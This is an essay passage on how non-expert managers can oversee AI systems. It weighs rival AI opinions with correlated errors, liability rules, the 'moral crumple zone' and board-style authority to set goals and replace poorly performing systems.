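The reply is right that the manager doesn't need to follow every step. But laypeople who govern experts usually have other support besides the professional ethics that Arrow emphasized, including rival experts. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, and a minister hears from advisers who would gain from exposing each other's mistakes. This works if the experts make different mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading AI models from different companies often make the same ones. A second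 AI opinion still helps, but agreement between two AI systems should reassure the manager less than agreement between two independent surgeons reassures a patient.

Rivals also have to be competent. Thousands of people in the medical profession understand the operation, so a colleague of the surgeon can make up for the patient's ignorance. If no person understands the concept behind the customer grouping, the manager can only ask other AI systems.

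Liability is the other main support, but it weakens when fault is hard to prove. Suppose a safety check costs an expert $1,000 and prevents a 1 percent chance of $500,000 in harm. The check is worth doing because it prevents $5,000 of harm on average, and an expert who has to pay for all the harm will do it. But if injured people can prove fault in only one case in ten, skipping the check costs her $500 on average, so she saves money by skipping it.

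Someone has to understand an operation to prove that the surgeon was at fault, but that can be a court rather than the patient, and it can happen afterward. The court can spend months on one operation and call other surgeons as witnesses. With an AI system, there may be no witness who can say whether the reasoning was careless, and the system itself has nothing to lose. The law could instead make the developer or the company pay for any harm a plan causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. A court would then need to know only that the plan caused the harm. This would give the developer or the company a reason to make plans safer, but it wouldn't help the manager recognize a bad one.

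Making the manager liable has mixed effects. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less blindly. Liability is useful if the manager is able to check, but otherwise it puts her in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system she could neither understand nor control.

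The comparison with boards and patients also supports a different kind of authority from the one the manager is supposed to have. A board decides what the company should build, how much risk to take and whether to keep the chief engineer, but it rarely corrects an engineer's calculations. It can base these decisions on results and on what rivals tell it. People could keep the same authority over AI systems by setting the systems' goals and limits and replacing those that perform badly. The manager could pass all four tests for such decisions but fail them for the winter plan. However, a board can dismiss its chief engineer because it can hire another. If the company's staff had forgotten how to plan a winter, they could replace the AI system only with another one, which might make many of the same mistakes.
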